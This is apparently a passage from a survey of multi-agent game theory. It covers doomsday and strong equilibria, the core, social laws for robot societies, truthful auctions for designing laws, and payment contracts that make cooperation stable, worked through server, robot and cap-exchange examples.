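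Chatterjee and Raman (2013), in *Assume-guarantee synthesis for digital contract signing*, applied the method to protocols that two parties use to exchange signed evidence over a network. The method produced a new protocol that is fair to both and free of attacks.

The guarantee becomes weaker if we extend it to three agents so that each wins if *all* the others win. Suppose B saves its job and crashes the server. A and C both lose, but A's guarantee covers only cases in which B and C both win, so the plan passes even though B needlessly made two agents lose. In the vote version, the plan fails because B and C can delete A's job and both still win.

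### Making everyone lose

A *doomsday equilibrium* closes this gap. *Doomsday Equilibria for Omega-Regular Games* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2013) defines it by two conditions. All agents win if they all follow the plan, and every agent loses if any group deviates and makes an agent still following the plan lose. With two agents, this is the same as a secure equilibrium in which both win, but with more agents it is stricter because it covers deviating groups of any size.

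On the shared-crash server, the crash is the doomsday. The plan fails in the other two versions because the deviators can win at a follower's expense.

Doomsday equilibria can exist where agents want something from each other. In an example from the same paper, Alice is selling Bob her house. If she has to transfer it first, Bob can keep it without paying, so she won't transfer it. But suppose there is a final step in which Alice either confirms or cancels the exchange. She transfers the house, Bob pays, and she confirms. If Bob doesn't pay, she cancels. Neither gets anything if she cancels, even if Bob has already paid.

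This is a doomsday equilibrium but not a co-equilibrium for these goals, because Alice can't make Bob buy the house.

The two notions are closely related all the same. Suppose the societal goal is that every agent wins. A doomsday equilibrium is then a co-equilibrium for a weaker individual goal, and so is the three-agent version of assume-guarantee synthesis:

| Guarantee | What each follower can ensure, whatever the others do |
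|---|---|
| co-equilibrium | It wins. |
| doomsday equilibrium | It wins, or every agent loses. |
| assume-guarantee synthesis | It wins, or at least one other agent loses. |

Each entry implies the one below it. If the agents have a separate societal goal, such as keeping the server up, we have to require that goal as well.

For long-run goals, we can therefore find a doomsday equilibrium the same way we find a co-equilibrium, but using the weaker individual goals from the table. This takes polynomial time for goals such as visiting a state again and again. Chatterjee and colleagues also show that exponential time is enough when agents see only part of the game's state. With several players and such limited views, the corresponding questions about Nash and secure equilibria are undecidable.

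Doomsday is a harsh remedy, however. In one of the paper's examples, three countries are at peace. If one attacks another, the victim punishes both the attacker and the third country, which loses even though it attacked nobody.

The threat may also be empty. A victim with a win-or-lose goal has already lost, so neither retaliating nor holding back makes it worse off. If retaliation would damage the societal goal, a collectively minded victim would hold back, and a deviator that knows this has no reason to fear doomsday. Agents of the kind that Enqvist and Goranko assume can therefore rely on doomsday only if it happens automatically or leaves the societal goal intact.

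Adding a deterrent can also make a system more fragile. Suppose we let any agent cancel all payments for the night, and each agent's strategy is to do so if it loses its job. The plan is then a doomsday equilibrium in all three versions of the server. But the vote version is no longer 1-immune, because one faulty agent can cancel everyone's pay.

### Groups that would rather do something else

The remaining guarantees are about whether a group of agents would do better by abandoning the plan. A *strong equilibrium* is resilient to groups of any size, so no group can deviate in a way that benefits all its members while everyone else keeps to the plan.

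Requiring a strong Nash equilibrium rules out some poor Nash equilibria. Suppose the plan for the shared-crash server is that all three agents crash it. All three lose, but none can win by deviating alone, because the other two still crash the server. The plan is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but it is not a strong one, because all three would win if they switched together to using the server.

Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative concurrent games*, object that if agents can form teams, outsiders are unlikely to keep their strategies fixed while a group deviates. They use the *core*, a standard notion for games with binding agreements. In their version, a plan is in the core unless some group of losers has a joint strategy that makes all its members win *whatever the outsiders do*.

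Every game with win-or-lose goals has at least one plan in the core. We can find one by starting with any plan. If some losing group can guarantee that all its members win, it switches to the strategy that does so, and its members then win whatever the other agents do. If another losing group can do the same, it switches too, which can't affect the first group's win. The set of agents with a guaranteed win grows with each switch, so the process must end, and the plan it ends with is in the core. This argument doesn't carry over to long-run average payoffs, for which the core can be empty with three or more players.

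If an agent can guarantee its own win, it wins under every plan in the core, because otherwise it could deviate by itself. If a larger group can guarantee a win for all its members, we can promise only that at least one of them wins under each plan in the core. Gutierrez and colleagues give an example in which player 1 always wins and chooses whether player 2 or player 3 wins too. Players 1 and 3 could together guarantee that both win, yet the plan in which player 1 chooses player 2 is in the core, because player 3 can't improve its outcome alone and player 1 has no reason to change its choice.

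The core guarantees even less on the shared-crash server. Only all three agents together can guarantee a win, because any agent left out could crash the server. The core therefore contains every plan in which at least one agent wins. In one such plan, A uses the server while B and C stay on their own machines and lose. This plan isn't even a Nash equilibrium, because B could win by joining A. It is still in the core because A might respond by crashing the server, although A would lose too.

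Gutierrez and colleagues define the *strong core* to exclude such far-fetched threats. A threat by outsiders to stop a deviation now counts only if they can carry it out while everyone who was winning before still wins. A can't keep B from winning on the server without losing its own job, so the plan that leaves B and C on their own machines is not in the strong core. However, some games have no plan in the strong core. This can't happen with two or three players, but an automated search through small games found a case with four.

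### Which guarantees hold on the server

For the plan in which all three agents use the server, the results are:

| Guarantee | Shared crash | Saved job | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| co-equilibrium (2-immune) | no | no | no |
| 1-immune | no | no | yes |
| doomsday equilibrium | yes | no | no |
| secure equilibrium | yes | no | yes |
| assume-guarantee | yes | yes | no |
| strong equilibrium | yes | yes | yes |
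| core and strong core | yes | yes | yes |

Only the concepts in the first two rows meet Enqvist and Goranko's condition that joining the plan can't compromise an agent's own goal, and 1-immunity meets it only against a single deviator. Doomsday and secure equilibria leave followers exposed, but an agent that harms them hurts its own goal too. That may be enough to deter a rival firm that wants its own jobs done, but it doesn't protect against a fault or an intruder. The shared-crash plan passes every test that depends on the agents' interests, yet one faulty agent can still keep all three from getting their jobs done.

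Between two programs, assume-guarantee synthesis gives the same protection as a secure equilibrium, but with three agents it no longer ensures that a deviator that harms others is also harmed. Strong equilibrium and the core rule out only deviations that benefit the deviators, so they do not protect a follower once everyone is winning. The saved-job plan satisfies both, although any agent could ruin the other two without harming itself.

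If each agent will settle for 4, the plan in which all three use their own machines passes every test in the table, but it gives up most of what they could earn. Only the vote version allows a compromise in which the agents earn the full 10 each and are still safe from any one deviator, so long as they are confident that no two of them will turn on the third.

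## Can rules laid down in advance make a contract possible?

The three agents that share a server have no contract if each wants to earn at least 5, because any of them can crash it. A designer who dislikes this game can change it by forbidding the crash. The table gives the least that an agent can earn from each action:

| Action | If the others may crash the server | If nobody may |
|---|---|---|
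| run a job on the server | 0 | 10 |
| run a job on its own machine | 4 | 4 |
| crash the server | 0 | forbidden |

Forbidding one action makes another safe, so under the ban, the plan in which all three agents use the server is a co-equilibrium that earns them 10 each.

How much this is worth depends on how the ban works. If the operator removes the crash command from the server, the agents are playing a new game, in which no deviation can hurt an agent that follows the plan. If the ban is only an instruction, the game is unchanged, and an agent is safe only as long as the others obey.

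A ban can only remove outcomes, so it can't get both robots upstairs in a lift that takes only one. In the narrow aisle a ban can help, but it has to settle both robots' first moves. If it only forbids Blue from going while Red is still at the other end, Red is safe, but Blue still depends on Red setting off. If it also forbids Red from waiting there, both are safe, and the only plan allowed is "Red first".

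### Useful laws

A restriction of this kind is a *social law*. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz presented the idea at a conference in 1992 and developed it in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). One of their examples is a plan to fill a university building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. No single programmer can plan for all of them, and robots that negotiate at every encounter may spend most of their time negotiating. A rule such as "keep to the right" prevents head-on collisions without a central controller or negotiation.

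In their formal model, a law is a set of pairs (*a*, φ), each of which forbids action *a* in every state where φ holds. The designer also picks *focal states*, the situations that agents may start from or want to reach. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states, an agent has a lawful plan that will take it from one to the other, whatever lawful actions the others take. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions to plan with, so the designer has to balance the two.

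Finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of states. Shoham and Tennenholtz's proof describes an agent that has to get through a row of stages. At each stage it can use any of three actions, but an action works only if the law forbids its opposite. Forbidding both makes both useless, so the designer has to choose between them, and one choice can affect many stages. Making these choices so that the agent can get through every stage is as hard as the standard problem of finding truth values that satisfy a list of conditions.

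The problem can be solved in polynomial time if each state has few transitions, the number of focal states is fixed, plans are short, and each plan always passes through the same states. Dropping any of the last three conditions makes it NP-complete again. The problem is also tractable for agents built from a few simple components, each affected by only a few laws. Even in the hard cases, the designer has to solve it only once, before the agents start.

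### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz also designed laws by hand for robots on an *n*-by-*n* grid. In each unit of time, a robot can stay put or move to a neighbouring square. Two robots collide if they are on the same square, and new destinations arrive at random. All three laws below prevent collisions. The last column gives the time for a trip of 1,000 steps on a grid with 1,000 rows, leaving out terms that grow more slowly than the grid.

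| Law | Number of robots | Guaranteed time for a trip of *t* steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows one loop through every square. | fewer than *n* | about *n*² | 1,000,000 |
| Robots use one-way streets between blocks. | far fewer than *n* | about *t* + 2*n* | 3,000 |
| Everyone follows a shared circuit, with some choice of route on the way. | fewer than *n* | 4*n* | 4,000 |

Robots on the single loop need no sensors, but one that has to reach the square just behind it must travel almost the whole loop. On the one-way streets, each robot must be able to sense the squares next to it. Neighbouring streets run in opposite directions, and the first robot to reach a junction goes first. Inside a block, robots follow a prescribed route and wait long enough for those ahead to finish.

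Robots spend much of the extra time standing still, when they can switch off their engines. On long trips, a robot following the one-way law therefore uses almost no more energy than it would with the grid to itself. Robots can also still choose which destinations to visit and in what order, which the designer could not have planned for them.

### Laws and societal goals

The traffic laws protect both the robots' own destinations and the shared goal of avoiding collisions. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, build both kinds of goal into the definition. For two agents, a law is useful if:

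- for each of its individual goals, an agent has a lawful strategy that achieves the goal against every lawful strategy of the other agent; and
- every combination of lawful strategies achieves the system's safety goals.

If each agent has one individual goal and the societal goal is a safety goal, this gives a co-equilibrium of the game restricted to lawful behaviour. It protects the societal goal more strongly than a co-equilibrium requires, because any lawful behaviour achieves that goal, not just one agreed plan.

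In the original game, however, usefulness is a weak requirement. With one goal per agent, a designer can take any plan that meets all the goals and forbid everything else. "Red first" is a useful law in this sense, even though a robot that breaks it can block the other forever. Designing a useful law is difficult when agents have many possible goals and one fixed plan can't serve them all.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prefer *minimal* laws, which are useful laws that would stop being useful if any restriction were removed. A law that forbids agents to crash the server or to use their own machines would also guarantee each agent 10, but the second ban is unnecessary. It would do harm if an agent later had a job that ran only on its own machine. Removing the unnecessary restrictions from a given law is computationally hard in general.

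### Laws that agents have reason to obey

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent obeys the law, and ask at the end of their paper how vulnerable a society would be to agents that don't. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), object that agents in such a model obey because their designers built them to, not because they benefit. If everyone else obeys, an agent might do better by breaking the law.

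In the example of Bill and Rose's caps, a law against keeping one's own cap is useful because it gives each player a payoff of 2. The problem is that each would get 3 by breaking the law while the other obeyed it.

Tennenholtz replied to this kind of worry with a theory of laws that are rational to obey. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, considers agents that judge an action by its worst outcome. This suits a contractor who is paid for what it can guarantee to deliver. Given a payoff *t* that the designer wants each of two agents to be sure of, a law is *stable* if it meets three conditions:

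1. Each agent has a lawful strategy that earns at least *t* against every lawful strategy of the other.
2. No forbidden strategy has a better worst outcome, as long as the other agent obeys.
3. All of an agent's lawful strategies have equally good worst outcomes.

A law that meets the first two conditions is *quasi-stable*. The third condition excludes lawful strategies that an agent would have no reason to use. The ban on crashing the server is quasi-stable if we extend the definition to three agents, because a crash earns nothing. To make it stable, we would also have to forbid agents from using their own machines, which guarantee only 4. Stability can therefore require a stricter law than minimality does.

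### Why a law can be stable when a convention is not

A *convention* is a law that leaves each agent exactly one strategy. A convention can secure any payoff *t* that a law can, but Tennenholtz proves that some games have a stable law and no stable convention. In those games, a designer who wants stability needs a law that leaves at least one agent a choice of strategies.

To see how, suppose Red and Blue each charge overnight at the north or the south dock, which earns them 1. A robot can instead raid a dock. If the other robot is charging there, the raider earns 2 and its victim 0. If not, the raider earns 0. These are Red's payoffs if Blue obeys a ban on raids:

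| Red's action | Blue charges north | Blue charges south | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| charge at either dock | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| raid north | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| raid south | 0 | 2 | 0 |

No convention that gives both robots 1 is stable, because Red knows which dock the convention assigns to Blue and can earn 2 by raiding that dock. The law "no raids" is stable because it lets each robot choose its dock, so a raider might pick the wrong one. Tennenholtz's own example, with two investors who have four options each, works the same way. When a law leaves agents some freedom, each can use that freedom to frustrate the other's deviations.

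This protection depends on how agents deal with uncertainty. If Red thinks Blue charges at the north dock three nights out of four, a raid there earns 1.5 on average, and a robot that maximises its average payoff will break the law. The same law holds for agents that minimise *regret*, the difference between what they got and the best they could have got. A robot that charges can regret at most the 1 point it would have gained from a successful raid, while a robot whose raid fails can regret 2. Tennenholtz shows that his main results extend to such agents.

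### When stable laws exist

Stable laws don't always exist. In one kind of game, one agent wants to match the other's action and the other wants to avoid a match, so any convention gives one agent a reason to switch. If all the payoffs differ, a law that allows an agent both actions isn't stable either, because one action's worst outcome is better than the other's. In the cap game, the only stable law forbids the exchange and gives each player a payoff of 1.

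For symmetric games and laws that treat both agents alike, Tennenholtz gives an exact test. A set of lawful strategies is stable with guaranteed payoff *t* if:

- every pair of lawful strategies earns each agent at least *t*;
- every forbidden strategy earns less than *t* against some lawful one; and
- every lawful strategy earns exactly *t* against some lawful one.

Rock, paper, scissors has no law of this kind that guarantees a draw. Any single choice loses to another, and if the law allows two, one beats the other. But suppose a game has four choices, where A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, and all other pairs draw. The law "only A or C" is stable in this game, because B would lose to A and D would lose to C.

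A computer can easily find a stable convention by checking each cell of the payoff table, but finding a stable law is NP-complete, even with the whole table as input. It becomes tractable if one agent has very few strategies compared with the other. If one agent has 10 strategies and the other has 1,000, a computer needs to try only the 1,023 ways of leaving the first agent at least one strategy. For each, it can quickly work out which strategies to allow the second agent.

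### Stable laws and co-equilibria

Like a Nash equilibrium, a stable law gives an agent a reason to obey if the other agent obeys, but doesn't protect it if the other disobeys. In the charging game, a robot that obeys can still lose its charge to a raider, and no action guarantees it a payoff of 1. The game has a stable law but no co-equilibrium for the goal of earning at least 1.

When goals are either met or missed, any plan in which all agents succeed is a stable convention, whether or not it is a co-equilibrium. If the designer wants everyone to succeed, any useful plan is therefore already stable. Tennenholtz's distinction between laws and conventions matters only when payoffs come in degrees.

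### When some agents do not comply

Logicians often call a social law a *normative system* and represent it as a set of moves to delete from the graph of a game. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007) model the decision to obey as a game itself. Each agent has a ranked list of goals, written in a temporal logic, and chooses whether to comply. These choices determine which moves remain, and each agent prefers the result that meets the highest goal on its list.

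Whether everyone complying is a Nash equilibrium of this game depends on the law. It is an equilibrium under a law against voting to delete another agent's job on the server, because one vote has no effect, but not under the law that makes Bill and Rose exchange caps. Deciding whether a system has any law that makes compliance an equilibrium is NP-complete.

Even agents with good incentives to obey a law may break it by accident. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) give the example of a message that fails to arrive. *Robust Normative Systems*, their paper, therefore offers three ways to measure how much disobedience a law can withstand: which agents' compliance is necessary or sufficient, what proportion of agents must comply, and what logical formula describes exactly the groups of compliers that are enough.

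The server shows how much laws can differ in this respect. Let A, B and C mean that the agent of that name complies. The ban on crashing works only if all three do, so its formula is A ∧ B ∧ C. The ban on votes to delete a job works if any two comply:

> (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ C)

No particular agent's compliance is necessary here, and a single fault does no harm. This is the protection that 1-immunity gives.

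*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that separates detecting a breach from judging what kind it is, so that its response can depend on the kind. The system punishes trolls and ignores them when revising the rules. It also punishes some other disobedience, but treats it as a sign that a rule may need reform.

### Automated checks and searches

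Software can check whether a law works when everyone obeys it. In *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017) use a standard planning language that describes each action by what it requires and what it changes. They call a law *robust* if each agent can achieve its goal whatever lawful plans the others choose. Robustness in this sense does not mean that the law still works when some agents break it. They translate the check into an ordinary planning problem, so existing planning programs can solve it.

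This check assumes that agents choose their plans in advance and never change them. *Automated verification of social law robustness for reactive agents* (Tuisov and Karpas, 2020) addresses agents that revise their plans as they go. *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) presents a program that searches for a robust law. It tests possible laws with the robustness check and uses the results to choose which laws to test next.

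*Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) makes laws more expressive by letting a ban depend on what agents are able to achieve, using alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). For example, a law could forbid a robot to enter an aisle whenever another robot could trap it there. Finding such laws is NP-complete, as it is for laws with simpler conditions.

A designer can also use bans to choose among equilibria. *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* considers norms that create an equilibrium with some desired behaviour or eliminate equilibria that lack it. For example, banning Blue from the goods lift removes the equilibrium in which both robots board the lift and break it. Red gets upstairs and the lift stays intact, but Blue still fails.

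### Weighing benefits against costs

Restrictions are rarely free, and a designer may have several aims that conflict. Ågotnes and Wooldridge (2010) therefore treat the design of a law as an optimisation problem. The value of a law η in a system *K* is the benefit of the restricted system, written *K* † η, minus the cost of every move that the law deletes. The lecture *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems* writes this as:

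> *u*(η) = *v*(*K* † η) − Σ *c*(*s*, *s*′), summed over the deleted moves from *s* to *s*′

Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, give an example with two agents that write to a shared storage unit. If both write at once, the system enters an error state for good. Avoiding that is worth 30 to the designer, and ten other properties are worth between 4 and 12 each. Forbidding an action costs agent 1 10 units and agent 2 15. Three of the laws they compare are:

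| Law | Benefit | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| no restrictions | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Neither agent may write while the other is in control. | 90 | 25 | 65 |
| In addition, the agent in control must write, which ends its turn. | 106 | 50 | 56 |

The middle law has the highest net value of the eight listed, but it lets an agent keep control forever. The strictest law ensures that each agent can always regain control eventually. That guarantee is worth 12 per agent, less 4 for losing the option to stay in control, so it adds 16 to the benefit and 25 to the cost. If each agent's individual goal is to get access, only the strictest of these three laws makes a contract possible, yet a designer who maximizes net value would reject it. When a designer assigns values to individual goals, the law with the highest net value may leave some of those goals unmet.

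### When only the agents know the costs

The calculation also assumes that the designer knows what each restriction costs the agents. Agents that expect compensation have a reason to exaggerate these costs when asked. Wu and colleagues solve this with an auction in which the designer buys restrictions from the agents. Each agent reports its cost per forbidden action, and the reports determine both the law and the payments.

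The payment rule makes honesty the best policy whatever the others report. Suppose that, given the other reports, the auction forbids two of an agent's actions if it reports a cost below 20, one if it reports between 20 and 30, and none above that. The agent receives 30 for one restriction and 20 more for the other, since these are the highest reports at which it would still have sold them. If its true cost is 10 per action, its options are:

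| Reported cost | Actions forbidden | Payment | True cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 20 | 2 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| between 20 and 30 | 1 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| above 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent earns the most by honestly reporting 10. The payment also covers the agent's costs, so the arrangement is individually rational, meaning that joining leaves no agent worse off.

To get truthful reports, the designer in this example pays 50 for restrictions that cost the agent 20. To limit such payments, the auction treats reported costs as higher than they are when it chooses a law. If every cost from 0 to some maximum is equally likely, it doubles each one. It may therefore choose a laxer law than a designer who knew the true costs would. Wu and colleagues prove that no other truthful and individually rational auction gives the designer a higher expected profit. Choosing the law is NP-hard,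 but they translate the problem into a form that standard optimisation software can handle.

Truthful reporting lets a designer choose a law without knowing the agents' costs in advance, but it doesn't make the agents obey. Wu and colleagues call their method self-enforcing because agents gain by accepting the restrictions, but their model deletes the forbidden actions after the auction. If those actions remained available, the agent in the example could take its payment of 50 and still use both of them, gaining 50 instead of 30, unless the payment depended on what it did.

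## Can payments and binding agreements make a contract possible?

Agents can agree to pay each other amounts that depend on what each does, instead of selling restrictions to a designer. These payments can make breaking a plan unprofitable and can compensate the agents that keep to it.

Davoust and Rovatsos (2020), in *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, call a scheme of this kind a social contract. Their contract changes the payoffs of a game, whereas Enqvist and Goranko's is a plan for playing one. It has to meet three conditions:

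- Self-interested agents bring about an outcome that is as good, by the society's own standard, as the best one in the original game.
- In every outcome, the agents' payoffs add up to no more than before, so no outsider has to fund the scheme.
- No agent expects to do worse than it would without the contract.

Bill and Rose can meet all three. Suppose they agree that if only one of them hands over a cap, they will split the resulting total of 3 equally, which means that the one who kept both caps pays the other 1.5:

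| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Bill defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Bill now does better by cooperating whatever Rose does. He gets 2 instead of 1.5 if she cooperates, and 1.5 instead of 1 if she defects. The same is true for Rose. Cooperation also guarantees each of them 1.5, so it is now safe for the goal "at least 1", which only defection could secure before. If the societal goal is a total of 4, the exchange is now a co-equilibrium, whereas the game had none without the payment.

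The defector pays the 1.5 to the other player, which protects Bill even if Rose defects by mistake or out of spite. If the defector paid it to an outsider, Bill and Rose would still have a reason to cooperate, but a player whose partner defected anyway would end up with 0.

### A contract for every game

Davoust and Rovatsos prove that every game has a contract of their kind if the societal goal is the highest possible social welfare. They assume that agents can transfer payoffs to each other, as they can with money. They also assume that all the agents know how they would play any given game, so that each can work out what it would get without a contract. The proof is a recipe for the new payoffs:

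| Step | In the cap game |
|---|---|
| Predict each agent's payoff without a contract. | Both defect and get 1. |
| Find an outcome with the highest total. | The exchange gives 4. |
| Calculate the surplus σ, the difference between the two totals. | σ = 4 − 2 = 2 |
| In the best outcome, give each agent its predicted payoff plus an equal share of σ. | 1 + 2/2 = 2 each |
| Divide the total of every other outcome in the same proportions. | 1.5 each after one defection, 1 each after two |

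If several outcomes tie for the highest total, the contract deducts a little from all but one of them, so that the agents know which to aim for. The surplus can't be negative, because no outcome has a higher total than the best one. Each agent can therefore receive what it would have had without the contract, plus a share of the surplus. The shares can be unequal, as long as no agent ends up with less than it would have had otherwise.

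The last step of the recipe gives each agent a fixed fraction of the total. Davoust and Rovatsos conclude that this makes the best outcome *dominant*, meaning that each agent's part in it is its best choice whatever the others do. That is true of the cap game but not of every game. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor. They earn 10 in total if both keep left and 8 if both keep right, and otherwise they block each other and earn nothing. If the recipe gives each robot half, each gets 5, 4 or 0. A robot that expects the other to keep right should still keep right, so they could settle on the worse outcome.

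A different payment rule closes this gap. Let every agent that departs from the plan pay a fine to each of the others. If a robot that keeps right has to pay the other 5, keeping left earns 5 whatever the other does:

| | Blue keeps left | Blue keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Red keeps left** | 5, 5 | 5, −5 |
| **Red keeps right** | −5, 5 | 4, 4 |

Keeping left is now each robot's best choice in every case. The same rule works in any one-round game with finitely many outcomes if the fines exceed anything an agent could gain by deviating and cover any harm to the others. The theorem therefore still holds. The rule also gives a co-equilibrium, because an agent that follows the plan gets either its agreed payoff or at least as much in compensation.

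### Fines need something to pay them with

A robot that has earned nothing can't pay a fine of 5 out of its earnings. This is a serious problem when a deviation destroys value instead of just transferring it. After a lone defection, Bill and Rose still have 3 to divide, but when one of the three agents crashes the shared server, neither that agent nor the agents using the server earn anything, so there is nothing to redistribute.

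A deposit solves this. Suppose each agent deposits 20 before the night begins, and an agent that crashes the server forfeits 10 to each of the others. An agent that runs its job on the server now gets 10 if nobody crashes it and at least 10 if somebody does. The plan in which all three use the server becomes a co-equilibrium for the goal "at least 5". Because the other agents are paid even if the crash was an accident, the deposit protects them better than a threat that works only on agents with something to gain or lose.

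Payments can protect an agent's goal only if money can meet that goal. In the narrow aisle, Red's goal is for its parcel to arrive. A fine may give Blue a reason to let Red through, but if Blue breaks down in the aisle, no payment will deliver the parcel. Payments can therefore create a co-equilibrium when the goals are about earnings, but for other goals they only influence what the other agents choose to do.

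### When agents expect different things

The proof relies heavily on the assumption that agents can predict how the game will be played. Suppose Bill and Rose each expect to keep their cap while the other hands one over. Each expects 3 and will reject any contract that offers less, but they can share at most 4. Davoust and Rovatsos suggest that software agents could avoid such misunderstandings by showing each other their decision programs while they negotiate. They add that risk-averse agents may prefer the near-certain payoff of a contract to a gamble on how the others will play, while risk-seeking agents may hold out for much more.

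An agent that compares the contract with its security level doesn't need to predict what others will do. Bill's security level in the cap game is 1, so a contract that guarantees him 1.5 is an improvement whatever he believes about Rose.

### Goals other than the highest total

The theorem fails for many other societal goals. Suppose Red alone decides between two outcomes:

| Outcome | Red | Blue | Total |
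|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Red chooses A, but a society that wants the worst-off agent to have as much as possible would prefer B. Any contract has to leave Red with at least 9 and Blue with at least 1. The agents never have more than 10 to share, so a contract can't change what either of them gets. Splitting the 10 equally would give Blue even more than B does, but Red would get only 5 and would never agree.

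Davoust and Rovatsos generalize this example. If a societal goal ever ranks a smaller total above a larger one, there is some game in which no contract achieves that goal. They also find that a contract can usually still bring an improvement if the agents would otherwise miss the highest total, because it can give the surplus to whoever is worst off.

But the improvement may be tiny. If we add an outcome C that gives Red 9.1 and Blue 0.8, Red chooses C, for a total of 9.9. A contract can move the agents to A and give Blue the surplus of 0.1, which raises Blue's payoff from 0.8 to 0.9, while B would have given it 4. Davoust and Rovatsos prove that the achievable share of the desired improvement can be as close to zero as we like.

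This limit also applies to a goal such as keeping a system running. If the precautions cost the agents more in total than the running system is worth to them, no scheme they fund themselves can leave all of them willing to take part. Someone who values the system for other reasons would have to contribute.

### Contracts that the agents propose

Davoust and Rovatsos prove that a suitable contract exists but leave open how agents would find it. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell added a negotiating stage in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022). One agent proposes a contract that specifies transfers of reward between agents and the conditions for each transfer. The contract is binding unless another agent vetoes it, in which case the agents play the original game. In one of their contracts for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector transfers 1.5 to the other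 player. In the cap game, this gives the same payoffs as splitting the total of 3.

Their main theorem covers subgame-perfect equilibria, which hold after every possible history. With the negotiating stage, *every* such equilibrium achieves the highest possible social welfare. This rules out the bad equilibria that remain under endless repetition.

Suppose Bill proposes the contract. Rose gets 1 if she vetoes it, so she will accept anything that gives her more. If Bill expected a total payoff below 4, he could propose a contract that raised the total and keep the increase for himself. He therefore has a reason to propose an efficient contract. In one such contract, Rose pays Bill 1 after an exchange, and a lone defector pays the other player 3.

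| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 3, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Bill defects** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Both do best by cooperating, whatever the other does. But Bill gets 3 and Rose gets 1, which is what she would have had without a contract. In general, the proposer gets the whole gain, by the same reasoning. The guarantee also depends on there being a single proposer, and it can fail if two agents make proposals.

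The theorem requires a sufficiently rich set of possible contracts. The transfers must be large enough to deter defection. If the largest permitted fine in the cap game were 0.5, a lone defector would keep 2.5 and still do better than by cooperating. The conditions must also be able to identify who deviated. If a contract could refer only to the total payoff, a total of 3 would show that one player had defected but not which one, so any transfer that deterred Bill from defecting would reward Rose for defecting.

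Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, extended the analysis to agents that see only part of the situation. Their result no longer guarantees the highest possible total welfare, but it shows that a richer set of contracts still leads to higher welfare.

Both papers test the idea on agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. The 2022 experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents in five games: two with a single move and three that simulate traffic, pollution and the use of a shared resource. The form of the contract was fixed, and the agents bargained over one number in it. In the pollution game, for example, the number was the payment an agent received from the others for cleaning up. The researchers compared these agents with selfish learners that had no contracts and with a single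 controller trained to maximize the total reward. With contracts, separate selfish agents learned behavior that was optimal or nearly optimal for the group.

Learning to negotiate proved harder in practice than in theory. An agent early in training plays badly under any contract, so it has little evidence about which ones are worth accepting. The 2024 paper's training method lets agents practise under many different contracts before they learn which to propose or accept.

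### How much has to change hands

The contracts so far attach payments to particular actions, which takes a good deal of drafting in a game with many states. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, propose a simpler agreement that agents make once, before play begins. Each agent commits to give the others a fixed share of whatever it earns. If every agent keeps a share *s* and divides the rest equally among the *n* − 1 others, an agent with reward *r*ᵢ ends up with

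> *r*′ᵢ = *s* · *r*ᵢ + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) · (the sum of the others' rewards).

In the cap game, neither player has a reason to defect as long as *s*, the share of earnings each keeps, is at most two thirds. At two thirds, if Rose cooperates, Bill gets 2 by cooperating and ⅔ × 3 = 2 by defecting. If Rose defects, he gets ⅓ × 3 = 1 by cooperating and also 1 by defecting. Since he is indifferent at that point, the players must hand over slightly more than a third of their earnings to make cooperation strictly better. If they hand over half, they get the same payoffs as when they split the total of 3.

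In Willis and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation creates more value than defection, and players can keep up to three quarters of their own rewards and still have reason to cooperate. The share they can keep measures how closely individual and shared interests already align.

The required transfers can grow quickly with the number of agents. Suppose each agent can give up 1 to create 2 for others, as Bill does when he hands over his cap. The formulas in the paper then give these results:

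| Number of agents | Share each can keep if its help benefits all the others equally | Share each can keep if it helps only the next agent in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 18% | 67% |
| 100 | 2% | 67% |

In the ring, each agent needs to share only with the one agent whose help it receives. When each agent's help benefits everyone, each recipient gains very little from any one helper and has little reason to pay for that help. The agents must then hand over almost everything they earn, which is close to having no individual interests.

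For less regular games, Willis and colleagues find the best shares with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. It maximises the smallest share that any agent keeps, under the conditions that cooperation gives each agent at least as high a payoff as defection, whatever the others choose. In one irregular three-player game, the agents could keep 49 per cent with tailored shares but only 36 per cent with equal shares. The number of conditions more than doubles with each additional agent. Solving the program for 17 agents took 86 seconds on a laptop, and each further agent roughly tripled the time, so 30 agents would take about four years.

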